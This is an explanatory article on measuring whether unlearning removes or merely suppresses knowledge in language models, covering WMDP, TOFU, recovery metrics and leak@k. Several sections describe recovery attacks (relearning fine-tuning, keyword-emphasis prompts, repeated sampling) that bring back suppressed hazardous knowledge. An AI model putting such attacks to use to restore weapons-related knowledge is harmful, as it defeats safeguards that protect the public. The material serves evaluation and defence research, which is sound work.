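# Measuring how much knowledge unlearning removes from a language model

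## Unlearning, and the question of whether knowledge is removed or suppressed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Demand for it in large language models has several sources. European privacy law gives people a right to have personal data erased, copyright holders object to the use of their books and articles, and developers worry that a model has learned facts that would help someone build a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021.

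The obvious way to remove knowledge from a model is to delete the unwanted text from the training data and retrain from scratch. This is too expensive at the scale of current models, so most practical methods alter the trained model instead. A model altered this way may stop giving an answer but still contain the knowledge in a form that ordinary questions don't reach, which isn't a concern with retraining. Researchers test for this with recovery attacks, which try to make the altered model produce the forgotten knowledge again. These attacks often recover only part of it.

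### What unlearning changes

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the model predicts text well, and what the model learns about a subject, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), is stored somewhere in them. The model processes a question through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its weights to produce intermediate numbers called activations, and the last layer turns these into probabilities for the next word. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, while the activations exist only for the text being processed. Most unlearning methods are a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller body of text, but they use an unusual training objective.

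An unlearning task has a forget set, which contains the data or questions covering the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which contains those covering the knowledge to keep. The base model is the model before unlearning. A never-taught model is trained without the forget set, so it shows how a model behaves when the knowledge is truly absent.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set instead of lowering it. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, describe gradient ascent alone as notoriously unstable at scale and prone to damage unrelated abilities. Gradient difference therefore adds ordinary training on the retain set, with a coefficient that sets how much weight this training gets.

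Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is adapted from methods for training chatbots on people's preferences between two replies. It treats the forget-set answers as replies to avoid and lowers their probability relative to what the original model gave them. This comparison with the original model restrains the training, so the model collapses much more slowly than it typically does under gradient ascent.

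Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets a model's activations rather than its answers. It scrambles the activations that forget-set text produces at a chosen layer and keeps the activations for other text close to their original values.

### The test beds

Much of the evidence about hazardous knowledge comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of expert-written questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The questions cover knowledge closely related to the dangerous material, so that the test doesn't reveal the material itself. The conference version has 3,668 questions with four options each, so a model that knows nothing and guesses at random will score about 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, scored 65.5% on the biology questions. After Li and colleagues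 applied one of their early unlearning methods, it scored 29.3%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented facts. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all the pairs and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because these people don't exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning text, so producing a comparison model that never learned about them takes only another fine-tuning run that leaves them out. TOFU's main score compares this model with the unlearned one. For each question, it computes the ratio between the probability of several wrong answers and that of a rephrased right answer, and a statistical test then checks whether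 the two models' ratios look alike. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well on this score.

A third benchmark, MUSE, scores a model on six criteria, including whether it still recites the forgotten text word for word, whether it still answers questions about that text, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in the training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that MUSE is inconsistent because it supplies a retrained model and uses it for the privacy criterion, but on the two memorisation criteria it simply counts lower overlap with the original text as better. They criticise WMDP more strongly because it has no precisely bounded forget set, and so no retrained model to compare with, and in their view it measures the suppression of a capability.

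### Why a wrong answer does not show absence

A model that scores 27% on WMDP after unlearning has not necessarily lost the knowledge. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), the model may also choose wrong answers because unlearning merely reshuffled its ranking of the options or destroyed its ability to produce coherent text. The paper also found that models with equal multiple-choice scores differed considerably when they had to answer in their own words.

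A model's output can show little of the information its activations carry because different parts of the model produce each. *Do LLMs Really Forget? (2026)* divides the model into a backbone, which builds the activations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a piece of information can bring its visible trace in the output close to zero, but it does not change how much of that information the activations carry, which depends only on the backbone.

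Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that were certain to retain the facts they had supposedly unlearned. He taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people, then unlearned some of the cities while keeping the lower layers frozen. For any input, those layers produce exactly the same activations as when the model could still answer, so the facts must still be there. He compared these models with never-taught ones using the AUROC, a statistic that is 0.5 when two groups are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate perfectly. On ordinary and reworded questions, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, so someone who could only ask questions would have had almost no way to tell the two kinds of model apart. The models were tiny and the facts were single words, and the difference may be easier to detect in larger models. Still, the result shows that a low score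 after unlearning is not enough to establish that the knowledge was removed.

A lower score is not always better. Yoon and colleagues observe that a model never taught the topic will sometimes give a partly correct answer from general background, while a model that refuses every question on the topic can score close to zero and resemble the never-taught model less than a higher-scoring model does. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about methods, that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal.

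The distinction affects how safe an unlearned model is. Li and colleagues argued that unlearned models are inherently safer because, even if a user jailbreaks one, it lacks the knowledge to help. That argument depends on the knowledge being gone from the weights. If the model has only stopped using it, the protection lasts until someone finds the right prompt or briefly fine-tunes the model.

### Two definitions of removal

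Deeb and Roger (2024) define removal precisely in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their example is the year the WHO was founded, 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training text would have given that year, and the trained weights would have been slightly different. Unlearning has removed the date only if nobody can tell from the unlearned weights which of the two years was in the training text. The weights may still vary because training involves chance, as long as that variation doesn't depend on the year.

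In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after training, and U the unlearning procedure, so that U(θ) stands for the unlearned weights. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ)).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone examines the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two years are equally likely at the start, H(Y) is one bit. If no possible way of examining the weights identifies the right year more reliably than a coin toss, the mutual information is zero. If some method identifies the right year three times in four, the weights contain at least 0.19 bits of information about it, and if a method succeeds nine times in ten, they contain at least 0.53 bits.

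The definition suits only answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Anyone who knows roughly what the WHO is can rule out a founding date a million years ago, even after the particular fact has been unlearned. The definition also covers every possible way of reading the weights, and no experimenter can try them all. Deeb and Roger therefore use an attack to estimate how much information remains. They fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and test it on others that cannot be inferred from them. High accuracy on the held-out facts means that the weights still held a good deal of information. Accuracy near chance means only that they probably held little, because, as Deeb and Roger note, a method that hid each fact in a different part of the model could defeat the attack without removing any facts.

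Yoon and colleagues defend a different standard, under which unlearning succeeds if the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set. Suppose the forget set is a single web page that gives the WHO's founding year. If a thousand other pages also give it, the retrained model would still learn the year, so the unlearned model should retain it too. By Deeb and Roger's definition, nothing has been removed in that case, because the year is still in the model. The retraining standard seems right for a request to delete one document, but for hazardous knowledge the concern is the fact itself, whichever documents the model learned it from.

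Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, approach the matter through the model's uncertainty. They picture its knowledge as a graph in which facts are links, for instance a link labelled "born in" from the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach to the town of Rantzau. Unlearning cuts the link. The model should then be about as uncertain of Wattenbach's birthplace as one whose training data never contained it:

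H(answer | question, unlearned model) ≈ H(answer | question, model trained without the fact).

In their usage, obfuscation adds false links but keeps the true one. Some of the probability on the correct answer, Rantzau, moves to a few distractors, so the model's uncertainty rises, but not to the level of a model that doesn't know the answer. In their illustration, an obfuscated model answers Berlin to an open-ended question. Given a choice of Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin, it still picks Rantzau because the true link remains. A model that had lost the link would spread its probability almost evenly over the three, or say that it does not know.

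This test catches a kind of failure that open questions miss, and it has a good baseline in the never-taught model. But it measures the model's output, which a developer can train directly. Sun and colleagues' own unlearning method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options of multiple-choice questions about the target person. We would then expect high uncertainty on other multiple-choice questions whether or not the birthplace is still in the weights, so an even spread is weak evidence of removal in Deeb and Roger's sense.

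Researchers also disagree on terminology. Sun and colleagues classify NPO as an obfuscation method, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression and reserve "obfuscation" for methods such as RMU that distort activations. In the broad sense, suppression is any state in which the weights still contain the information but the model does not normally use it.

### What a single threshold hides

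Both definitions lend themselves to a yes-or-no verdict, and much of the literature gives one. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) sorts unlearned models into named states with a tolerance of 5%. One condition for the label "obfuscation" is that the target's name appears in at most 5% of the model's replies, so a change from 4.9% to 5.1% can cost a model the label. Another survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), adds a middle category between behavioural suppression and true forgetting, for knowledge that is weaker but not gone. This is an improvement, though the category includes a wide range of knowledge loss.

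Suppose three models derived from a base model that scores 64% on four-choice questions all drop to 25% after unlearning, and the same recovery attack brings them back to 35%, 50% and 63%. Any single threshold for labelling the knowledge "removed" or "suppressed" will give at least two of these models the same label. If an evaluator calls knowledge "suppressed" whenever accuracy returns to 45% or more, the models at 50% and 63% share that label, although the first is still 14 points below the base model and the second is only 1 point below. If the threshold is 60%, the models at 35% and 50% are both labelled "removed", although the first has regained 10 of the 39 points it lost and the second has regained 25.

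Measurement error adds to the problem when a model's accuracy is close to the threshold. Deeb and Roger ran their test twice, with a different set of 157 questions each time, and estimated the uncertainty at up to about 5.5 percentage points. On a test of that size, a model whose true accuracy is 47% could score above or below a 45% threshold by chance.

A graded result is more useful than a binary verdict because the acceptable amount of returning knowledge depends on the use. A partial return that would be tolerable for a copyrighted novel might not be for virology. Whoever eventually decides whether to release the model can set a threshold for that use if they have the graded result, which they can't recover from a binary verdict.

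Final accuracy is also only part of the result of an attack. If a model returns to 63% after training on a handful of sentences, the knowledge was still there and only lightly suppressed. If the same return takes weeks of training on biology papers, the attacker may have taught the model the subject again. When an attack ends at 50%, the attacker may have stopped too early, or more data and computation may no longer help. A description of what unlearning did therefore needs three quantities: the fraction of the lost knowledge that returns, the data and computation needed to bring it back, and the ceiling, which is the accuracy at which the return stops.

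## The recovered fraction: how it is calculated and what each formula hides

Suppose a base model answers 64% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. Unlearning lowers its accuracy to 30%, and a recovery attack raises it to 49%. The recovered fraction depends on the baseline the formula uses. It is 77% when measured from zero, 56% when measured from the unlearned model's accuracy, and 62% when measured from the 25% expected from guessing.

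### Three formulas for the same result

Write b for the base model's accuracy, u for the unlearned model's accuracy before the attack, a for its accuracy after the attack, and c for the accuracy of random guessing. The simplest measure is the accuracy ratio, which Deeb and Roger call the Recovery Rate:

accuracy ratio = a / b = 49 / 64 ≈ 77%.

Deeb and Roger obtain b by running the same attack on the base model as on the unlearned one. The attack trains the model on multiple-choice questions, which can improve any model's score. The example assumes that the base model stays at 64% after the attack. If it rose to 70%, the accuracy ratio would be 70% instead of 77%.

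A model that knows nothing about the subject still gets 25% of the questions right, so its accuracy ratio is 25/64, or about 39%. The unlearned model in the example had a ratio of 47% before the attack. Someone who reads 77% as "about three quarters of the knowledge came back" will therefore overestimate the recovery.

The gap recovered counts from the unlearned model's score:

gap recovered = (a − u) / (b − u) = (49 − 30) / (64 − 30) ≈ 56%.

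Gap recovered is the share of the lost accuracy that the attack restored, so it is zero if the attack achieves nothing. It depends heavily on how far accuracy fell before the attack. If another unlearned model scores 45% before the attack and also ends at 49%, its gap recovered is 4/19, or 21%. The attacker gets the same accuracy from both models, but the one that forgot less appears much more resistant.

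The chance-corrected ratio subtracts the guessing rate from both scores:

chance-corrected ratio = (a − c) / (b − c) = (49 − 25) / (64 − 25) ≈ 62%.

The calculation assumes that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with accuracy c. Its overall accuracy is then k + (1 − k)c, so k is (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). On this assumption, the base model knows 52% of the answers and the attacked model knows 32%, so the recovered fraction is 32/52, or 62%. But a model that doesn't know an answer can often rule out an option or two from general knowledge. Another measure, net recovery, therefore uses the score of a never-taught model as its baseline instead of c.

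Correcting for chance matters most when the base model is not much better than guessing. An accuracy ratio of 88% corresponds to a chance-corrected ratio of 83% if the base model scores 90%, but only 68% if it scores 40%. Equal accuracy ratios on two benchmarks can therefore mean quite different amounts of recovery.

*POPS* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, shows how guessing can leave accuracy little room to fall. Its base model scored 43.5% on multiple-choice questions and 40.2% after gradient ascent, a relative drop of 7.6%. On fill-in-the-blank questions, which the model can't answer by elimination, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 14.5%, a relative drop of 44%. Correcting for chance raises the multiple-choice drop to about 18%, so guessing explains only part of the difference. The rest probably comes from the question format, since recognising an answer is easier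 than producing one.

Correcting for guessing doesn't help when accuracy fell because unlearning broke the model. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Zephyr-7B whose accuracy on WMDP's biology questions had fallen to 26% after unlearning with NPO. When they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and when they asked it to answer in its own words, it produced gibberish. An attack that only got this model answering questions again could raise its score, and all three formulas would count the increase as recovered knowledge.

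The forgetting score doesn't always reveal this kind of damage. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measured how strongly a model's predictions on a text depend on each of its weights, and how far unlearning shifts that dependence. They call the result "globally destructive" if the shift on ordinary text is at least three quarters as large as the shift on the target subject or its close neighbours. Across 12 methods, they found that models with similar forgetting scores could differ substantially in how destructive the unlearning was. An evaluator can check for such damage by reporting accuracy on unrelated questions before and after the attack. If that accuracy also rises, some of the apparent recovery comes from repairing general damage.

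### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger's experiment, first published in 2024 and later revised, is the most thorough use of the accuracy ratio. Their attack trains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others. The facts need to be as independent as possible, because otherwise the training could reteach the model the answers to the test. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help the model work out when Pac-Man came out.

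They used four datasets:

- **Years** consists of major events of the 20th century and the years in which they happened.
- **MMLU** is a broad collection of exam questions. Deeb and Roger grouped its subjects into ten categories with little in common, then used four for the attack, one for testing and five as the retain set.
- **WMDP-Deduped** is a filtered version of the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The original contains near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, so training on some of it could teach the answers to the rest. The filter was aggressive and kept 785 of 3,260 questions.
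- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random birth years. No model could know these facts from its original training, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3, an open model with eight billion weights. Deeb and Roger used plain statements for unlearning, which GPT-4o had rewritten from the questions, but used multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test. A method therefore could not succeed just by making the model worse at handling one format.

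They compared three unlearning methods, which were gradient difference, RMU and random incorrect answer (RIA). RIA trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option of a question. Every method can lower accuracy further if the experimenter accepts more damage elsewhere, so the main comparison includes only models whose accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5% of its original value.

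Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. In the attack, Deeb and Roger trained the model on four parts (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They averaged the scores from their two runs. They tried six learning rates, which set the size of each training step, made six passes through the data with each, and kept the best test score. Keeping the best score favours the attacker, which is appropriate when testing what the weights still hold, but it also inflates the result slightly because the best of many scores on the same questions is partly luck.

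On the three datasets of facts from the model's original training, the accuracy ratio was at least 88% for every method. For a base model at 64% accuracy, the chance-corrected ratio would be about 80%, so recovery is high under either formula. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retain set had dropped to 25%, the attack still brought accuracy on the forgotten facts back to a high level. They also attacked the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost.

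Deeb and Roger tested how well the attack recovers facts that are certainly still in the model. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on random birthdays, until the model reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the other half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, even though the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. The model still scored 82% on the retain set, which consisted of other birthdays, so it had learned not to output the birthdays of particular people. The attack raised accuracy on the forget set to 83%.

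This result helps calibrate the formulas because all of the facts were still in the weights, so each formula should ideally have given 100%. If we take 98% as the base accuracy, the accuracy ratio is 85%, the gap recovered is 76% and the chance-corrected ratio is 79%. An attack can evidently leave around a fifth of the knowledge unrecovered even when unlearning has removed none of it. The shortfall may differ for other methods, but here it is larger than the 12% missing from an accuracy ratio of 88%.

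A weak attack would leave more of the knowledge unrecovered. Deeb and Roger also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, and had to search a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods. With that search, the protected model became as accurate as the original did after the same fine-tuning. A low recovered fraction from a single training setting is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

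### How sampling error affects the fraction

The uncertainty of about 5.5 percentage points in Deeb and Roger's scores is a 95% margin for the two test runs together, or 314 answers. It comes from the usual formula for a proportion in the worst case, when accuracy is 50%:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 314) ≈ 0.055.

The margin of error grows when we turn accuracy into a fraction, because we divide it by a number smaller than one. In the opening example, an error of 5.5 points in the attacked model's 49% becomes an error of 5.5/64, or about 9 points, in the accuracy ratio. The chance-corrected ratio divides by 39 points, so its error is about 14 points, and the gap recovered divides by 34 points, so its error is about 16.

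The scores of the base model and the unlearned model are uncertain too. The last column of the table gives the margin if every measured score has an independent error of 5.5 points.

| Measure | Value in the example | Value for a model that guesses | Margin from the attacked score alone | Margin from all measured scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ratio | 77% | 39% | ±9 points | ±11 points |
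| Gap recovered | 56% | −15% | ±16 points | ±20 points |
| Chance-corrected ratio | 62% | 0% | ±14 points | ±17 points |

If all the models answer the same questions, their errors are not independent, because an easy set raises all their scores. The true margins are therefore probably somewhat smaller than those in the last column. Even so, an experiment of this size could not reliably distinguish a gap recovered of 56% from one of 45%. Counting only the error in the attacked score, reducing the margin on the chance-corrected ratio to 5 points would require about 2,500 answers, roughly twice the number of biology questions in WMDP.

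The accuracy ratio has a compressed scale, on which a model with no knowledge at all still scores 39%. A 9-point difference on it therefore represents a larger difference in knowledge than 9 points on the corrected scale, so having the smallest margin in the table isn't a reason to prefer it.

### Facts taught by fine-tuning

Random Birthdays differed from the other datasets. The accuracy ratio was still high after RMU but below 35% after gradient difference and RIA. Someone who took these lower ratios at face value might conclude that the model recovered about a third of the birthdays.

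To find out how much the attack itself teaches, Deeb and Roger ran it on a model that had never seen the birthdays. The best accuracy was 31.2%. This is not directly comparable to the 35%, which is a ratio. But no base model can score above 100%, so a ratio below 35% means the unlearned models scored below 35% after the attack. That is less than 3.8 points above the never-taught model, which is within the sampling error.

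If the base model knew the birthdays as well as the model in the frozen-layer test, which reached 98%, the never-taught model's accuracy ratio would be about 32%. Corrected for chance, the never-taught model would score about 8% and the unlearned models below 13%. Gradient difference and RIA seem to have left little or no knowledge that this attack could recover.

The frozen-layer test strengthens this evidence. It used the same kind of birthdays and the same attack, which brought accuracy back to 83%. So the low scores after ordinary gradient difference and RIA don't simply mean that the attack fails on facts of this kind. But those methods could still be hiding the facts in a way that the attack doesn't undo.

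Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. They tested only one dataset of this type, and in their first version some names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birth years. With those duplicates, the attack did recover the information. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, they corrected the dataset and the result reversed. It is a little worrying that a few repeated names could make so much difference.

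They recommend testing unlearning on facts from a model's original training, because facts added by fine-tuning can make a method look better than it is. TOFU also uses fine-tuning to teach models about its invented authors, so a low recovered fraction on TOFU may not carry over to hazardous knowledge that a model learned from many documents.

### Counting recovery question by question

The formulas so far compare total scores, which don't show whether the same answers came back. A model could get 49 of 100 questions right after an attack partly by answering questions that the base model got wrong. Item-level recovery avoids this by considering only the questions that the base model got right and the unlearned model got wrong. The evaluator counts how many of these the model gets right after the attack.

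Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used this measure on six unlearning methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each with two ways of protecting retained knowledge; RMU; and a method that subtracts from the weights the change that extra training on the forget set would produce. Their attack only adds a phrase to the question, emphasising the words the base model had relied on, and leaves the weights unchanged. On average it restored 51.2% of the forgotten items on a set of BBC news articles, 30.7% on the Harry Potter books and 54.4% on WMDP's biology questions.

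These averages conceal large differences between datasets. For RMU, the figures were 9.5% on the news articles, 14.3% on the books and 63.4% on WMDP. Some of the percentages also appear to rest on very few questions, since two questions out of 21 would give 9.5%. A difference of a few points between methods on the news articles may therefore come from a single answer.

Guessing can make item-level recovery positive even when no knowledge has returned. Take 64 four-choice questions that the base model answered correctly, and suppose unlearning has removed all of the model's knowledge. The model gets 16 right by luck, so the evaluator lists the other 48 as forgotten. If the model guesses again after the attack, it will get about 12 of those 48 right, and item-level recovery will be about 25%. It will also get about 12 of the original 16 wrong, so its accuracy will stay about the same and the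 gap recovered will be about zero.

Repeated attempts inflate the recovered fraction further by giving the model more chances to guess correctly. Zhang and colleagues try different sets of emphasised words for a question. If one success is enough, three blind guesses would recover 58% of four-choice questions, so their WMDP average of 54.4% is hard to interpret without a control model that never knew the answers. Their figures for the news articles and the books are more convincing because those questions require the model to answer in its own words.

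Zhang and colleagues also report a "destructive rate", the share of answers that are irrelevant or nonsensical. With further training, one version of NPO went from high recovery to a high destructive rate. Its recovery fell at least partly because the model could no longer answer properly.

The result also depends on the type of question. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, define forget quality as one minus the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the base model's, measured without an attack. They tested the weight-subtraction method on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, using questions that require different patterns of reasoning. Forget quality was 63.5% when the model had to link two facts in a chain, but 27.6% when it had to reason backwards from a false consequence. The model therefore kept 36.5% of its base accuracy on the first type of question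 and 72.4% on the second, although both tested the same underlying knowledge. Another method had a forget quality of −54.8% on one type of question, which means that accuracy rose by more than half after unlearning.

(The term "recovery rate" has two meanings in this literature. Deeb and Roger use it for a ratio of two total scores, while Zhang and colleagues and Qian and colleagues use it for the share of forgotten questions that an attack restores.)

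*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested whether J-Access, a score of how accessible the forgotten knowledge is before an attack, could predict which items the attack would recover. Models with higher scores recovered more after relearning, and the correlation was still +0.33 after allowing for how much each model had forgotten and how useful it remained. For single questions, however, the predictions were close to random, so a developer who needs to know whether a particular fact will come back still has to try to recover it.

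### Answers that appear only some of the time

Most benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question and use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next word at every step. This can miss knowledge the model still has. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 35% and a wrong one 40%, greedy decoding will produce the wrong one every time.

One remedy is to measure the probability of the correct answer directly. By Qiu and colleagues' reasoning, any consistent preference for correct answers over incorrect ones is a sign of knowledge that greedy answers may not reveal. This requires access to the model's probabilities, and the evaluator must decide which wording of the answer to score.

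Another remedy is to sample many answers from the model, choosing each word at random according to its probability, as many deployed systems do. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the amount leaked in each answer as a random quantity and calculate upper bounds on it, which a single greedy answer does not allow. If 100 sampled answers contain no leak, their method gives 95% confidence that the chance of a leak in the next answer is below about 3%, or about 0.3% after 1,000 answers without a leak.

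An average over samples can still hide rare but complete leaks. If one model reveals the whole secret in 5 answers out of 100 and nothing in the others, while another reveals a twentieth of it every time, both leak 5% on average. For use during development, Scholten and colleagues therefore add twice the standard deviation to the average, which gives about 0.49 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

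The measure leak@k, from Reisizadeh and colleagues, concentrates on the most revealing of k sampled answers. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of those answers, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a complete one, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

where E stands for the expected value. When each score is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the k answers contains the forgotten knowledge. For a question with a leak probability of p per answer, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A leak that occurs in one answer out of a hundred will thus appear at least once in 128 answers about 72% of the time.

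An evaluator could draw k answers and take the highest score, but the result would vary a lot from one draw to the next. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, usually 200, and work out the average result over every possible selection of k answers. With scores of 0 or 1, and c now standing for the number of leaking answers, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection contains no leak. If 10 of 200 answers leak, the estimate of leak@8 is about 34%.

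They applied this to a small Llama model on TOFU, with a separate language model checking whether each answer implied the correct one.

| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never-taught model | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
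| RULE with gradient difference | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The 74.5% for NPO is less alarming than it looks because a model that never saw the authors reaches 62.2% with the same number of attempts. Many TOFU questions have answers that a model can eventually guess, such as the field an author writes about. Repeated sampling still makes the difference between the two models clearer, with NPO's lead growing from 3.7 points with one answer to 12.3 points with 128.

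BLUR-NPO scores below the never-taught model throughout, but this doesn't prove that it removes knowledge better. This caution applies even more to RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose. During unlearning, RULE samples the model's answers, finds those that leak, and adds them to the forget set. This trains the model against the behaviour that leak@k measures, so RULE's score of 4.1% is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

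Leak@k also depends on how the evaluator samples. One common setting, top-p, restricts each choice to the most probable words that together account for a share p of the total probability. Another, temperature, makes unlikely words more likely when it is raised. On TOFU, leakage barely increased with the number of answers when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, but it rose sharply when p was 1. A report of leak@k needs to include both p and the temperature.

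Multiple-choice questions are a poor fit for the measure because a model that guesses at random among four options has a 90% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage on WMDP after RMU rose with k, the number of attempts. The free-form version of that test is better evidence, since lucky guesses at a letter can't produce the leakage.

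Sampling a model's answers many times can still miss knowledge that a differently worded question would bring out. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated sampling with their keyword attack, which used a greedy answer to each prompt, on the same unlearned models. Sampling recovered 33.8% of the forgotten items on the news articles and 15.3% on the books, while the keyword attack recovered 51.2% and 30.7%.

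## Recovery or new learning: comparison with a model that never knew

A relearning attack trains the unlearned model, so it may teach the model new things as well as restore forgotten knowledge. Suppose an unlearned model scores 28% on a set of four-choice questions before an attack and 52% after it. If a model that was never taught the material reaches 40% after the same attack, new learning could account for much of the unlearned model's gain.

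The attack data may imply some of the test answers, but the attack can also raise the score without teaching the model the forgotten facts. The data may share an accidental pattern with the test, such as the correct option tending to be the longest, or the attack may just give the model practice with multiple-choice questions, which small models often handle badly. A model that was never taught the facts gets the same help from the attack, so its score afterward is the natural baseline.

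### Net recovery

Write n for the never-taught model's accuracy after the attack, and a and b for the accuracy of the unlearned model and the base model after the same attack. Then

net recovery = (a − n) / (b − n).

If the base model scores 65% in the example, net recovery is

(52 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 12 / 25 = 48%.

The gap recovered is (52 − 28) / (65 − 28) = 24/37, or about 65%, assuming the base model also scored 65% before the attack. Net recovery is 0% when the unlearned model ends level with the never-taught model and 100% when it ends level with the base model. Unlike the gap recovered, net recovery doesn't depend on the unlearned model's score before the attack.

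This is the chance-corrected ratio with n in place of the guessing rate, so it can also be read as a ratio of knowledge. If each model does as well as a never-taught model on the questions it doesn't know, the base model in the example knows about 42% of the answers and the unlearned model knows 20% after the attack, which is 48% as much as the base model.

The calculation assumes that the unlearned model learns from the attack as easily as the never-taught model does. This assumption can fail if unlearning damaged the model. Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of an eight-billion-weight Llama model. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten questions, but the versions whose behaviour on ordinary text had changed most after unlearning regained little because their general behaviour had collapsed. A collapsed model would have low net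 recovery even if its weights still contained the knowledge.

Net recovery can be negative. *UNO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, trained unlearned models on 20 examples of a forgotten class and compared them with a retrained model after the same training. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer images of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, while on celebrity faces every one produced more. Each figure comes from a single run and 128 images. A negative value means that the unlearned model learns the class less readily than a model that was never taught it, so the two still differ.

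Net recovery also has a larger sampling error than the earlier measures because its denominator is smaller. If each score has an error of 5.5 points, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment, the 48% in the example has a margin of error of about 22 points from the attacked score alone and 27 points from all three scores. Reducing the full margin to 10 points would take roughly 2,300 answers per model. If, after the attack, the never-taught model does nearly as well as the base model, the error is too large for the measure to be useful.

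### Learning TOFU without having seen it

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom helped create TOFU, showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that new learning is a real problem on that benchmark. They produced 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each author, and trained Phi-1.5, a small open model, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it could not have known the authors, but its accuracy on held-out questions about other authors still rose significantly.

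Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to spurious correlations in the dataset. This is plausible because GPT-4 invented all the authors, and their lives probably resemble one another. Some of the rise may instead come from practice with the question format, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Both would raise the never-taught model's score, so the distinction doesn't affect net recovery. A relearning result on TOFU without a never-taught model for comparison probably overstates how much knowledge survived unlearning.

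### How the format changes the result

Comparison with a never-taught model can't correct for an attack that is too weak, and an attack's strength seems to depend on its format. Feng and colleagues tested two models that had unlearned WMDP's biology section, one with NPO on multiple-choice questions and the other with RMU on full documents. They trained each on retained biology material, once as questions and once as documents. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the attack used the same format as the unlearning. However, there were only two models, and they differed in unlearning method as well as format. A model unlearned with RMU might relearn from fewer examples when they are documents, whatever the format of its forget set.

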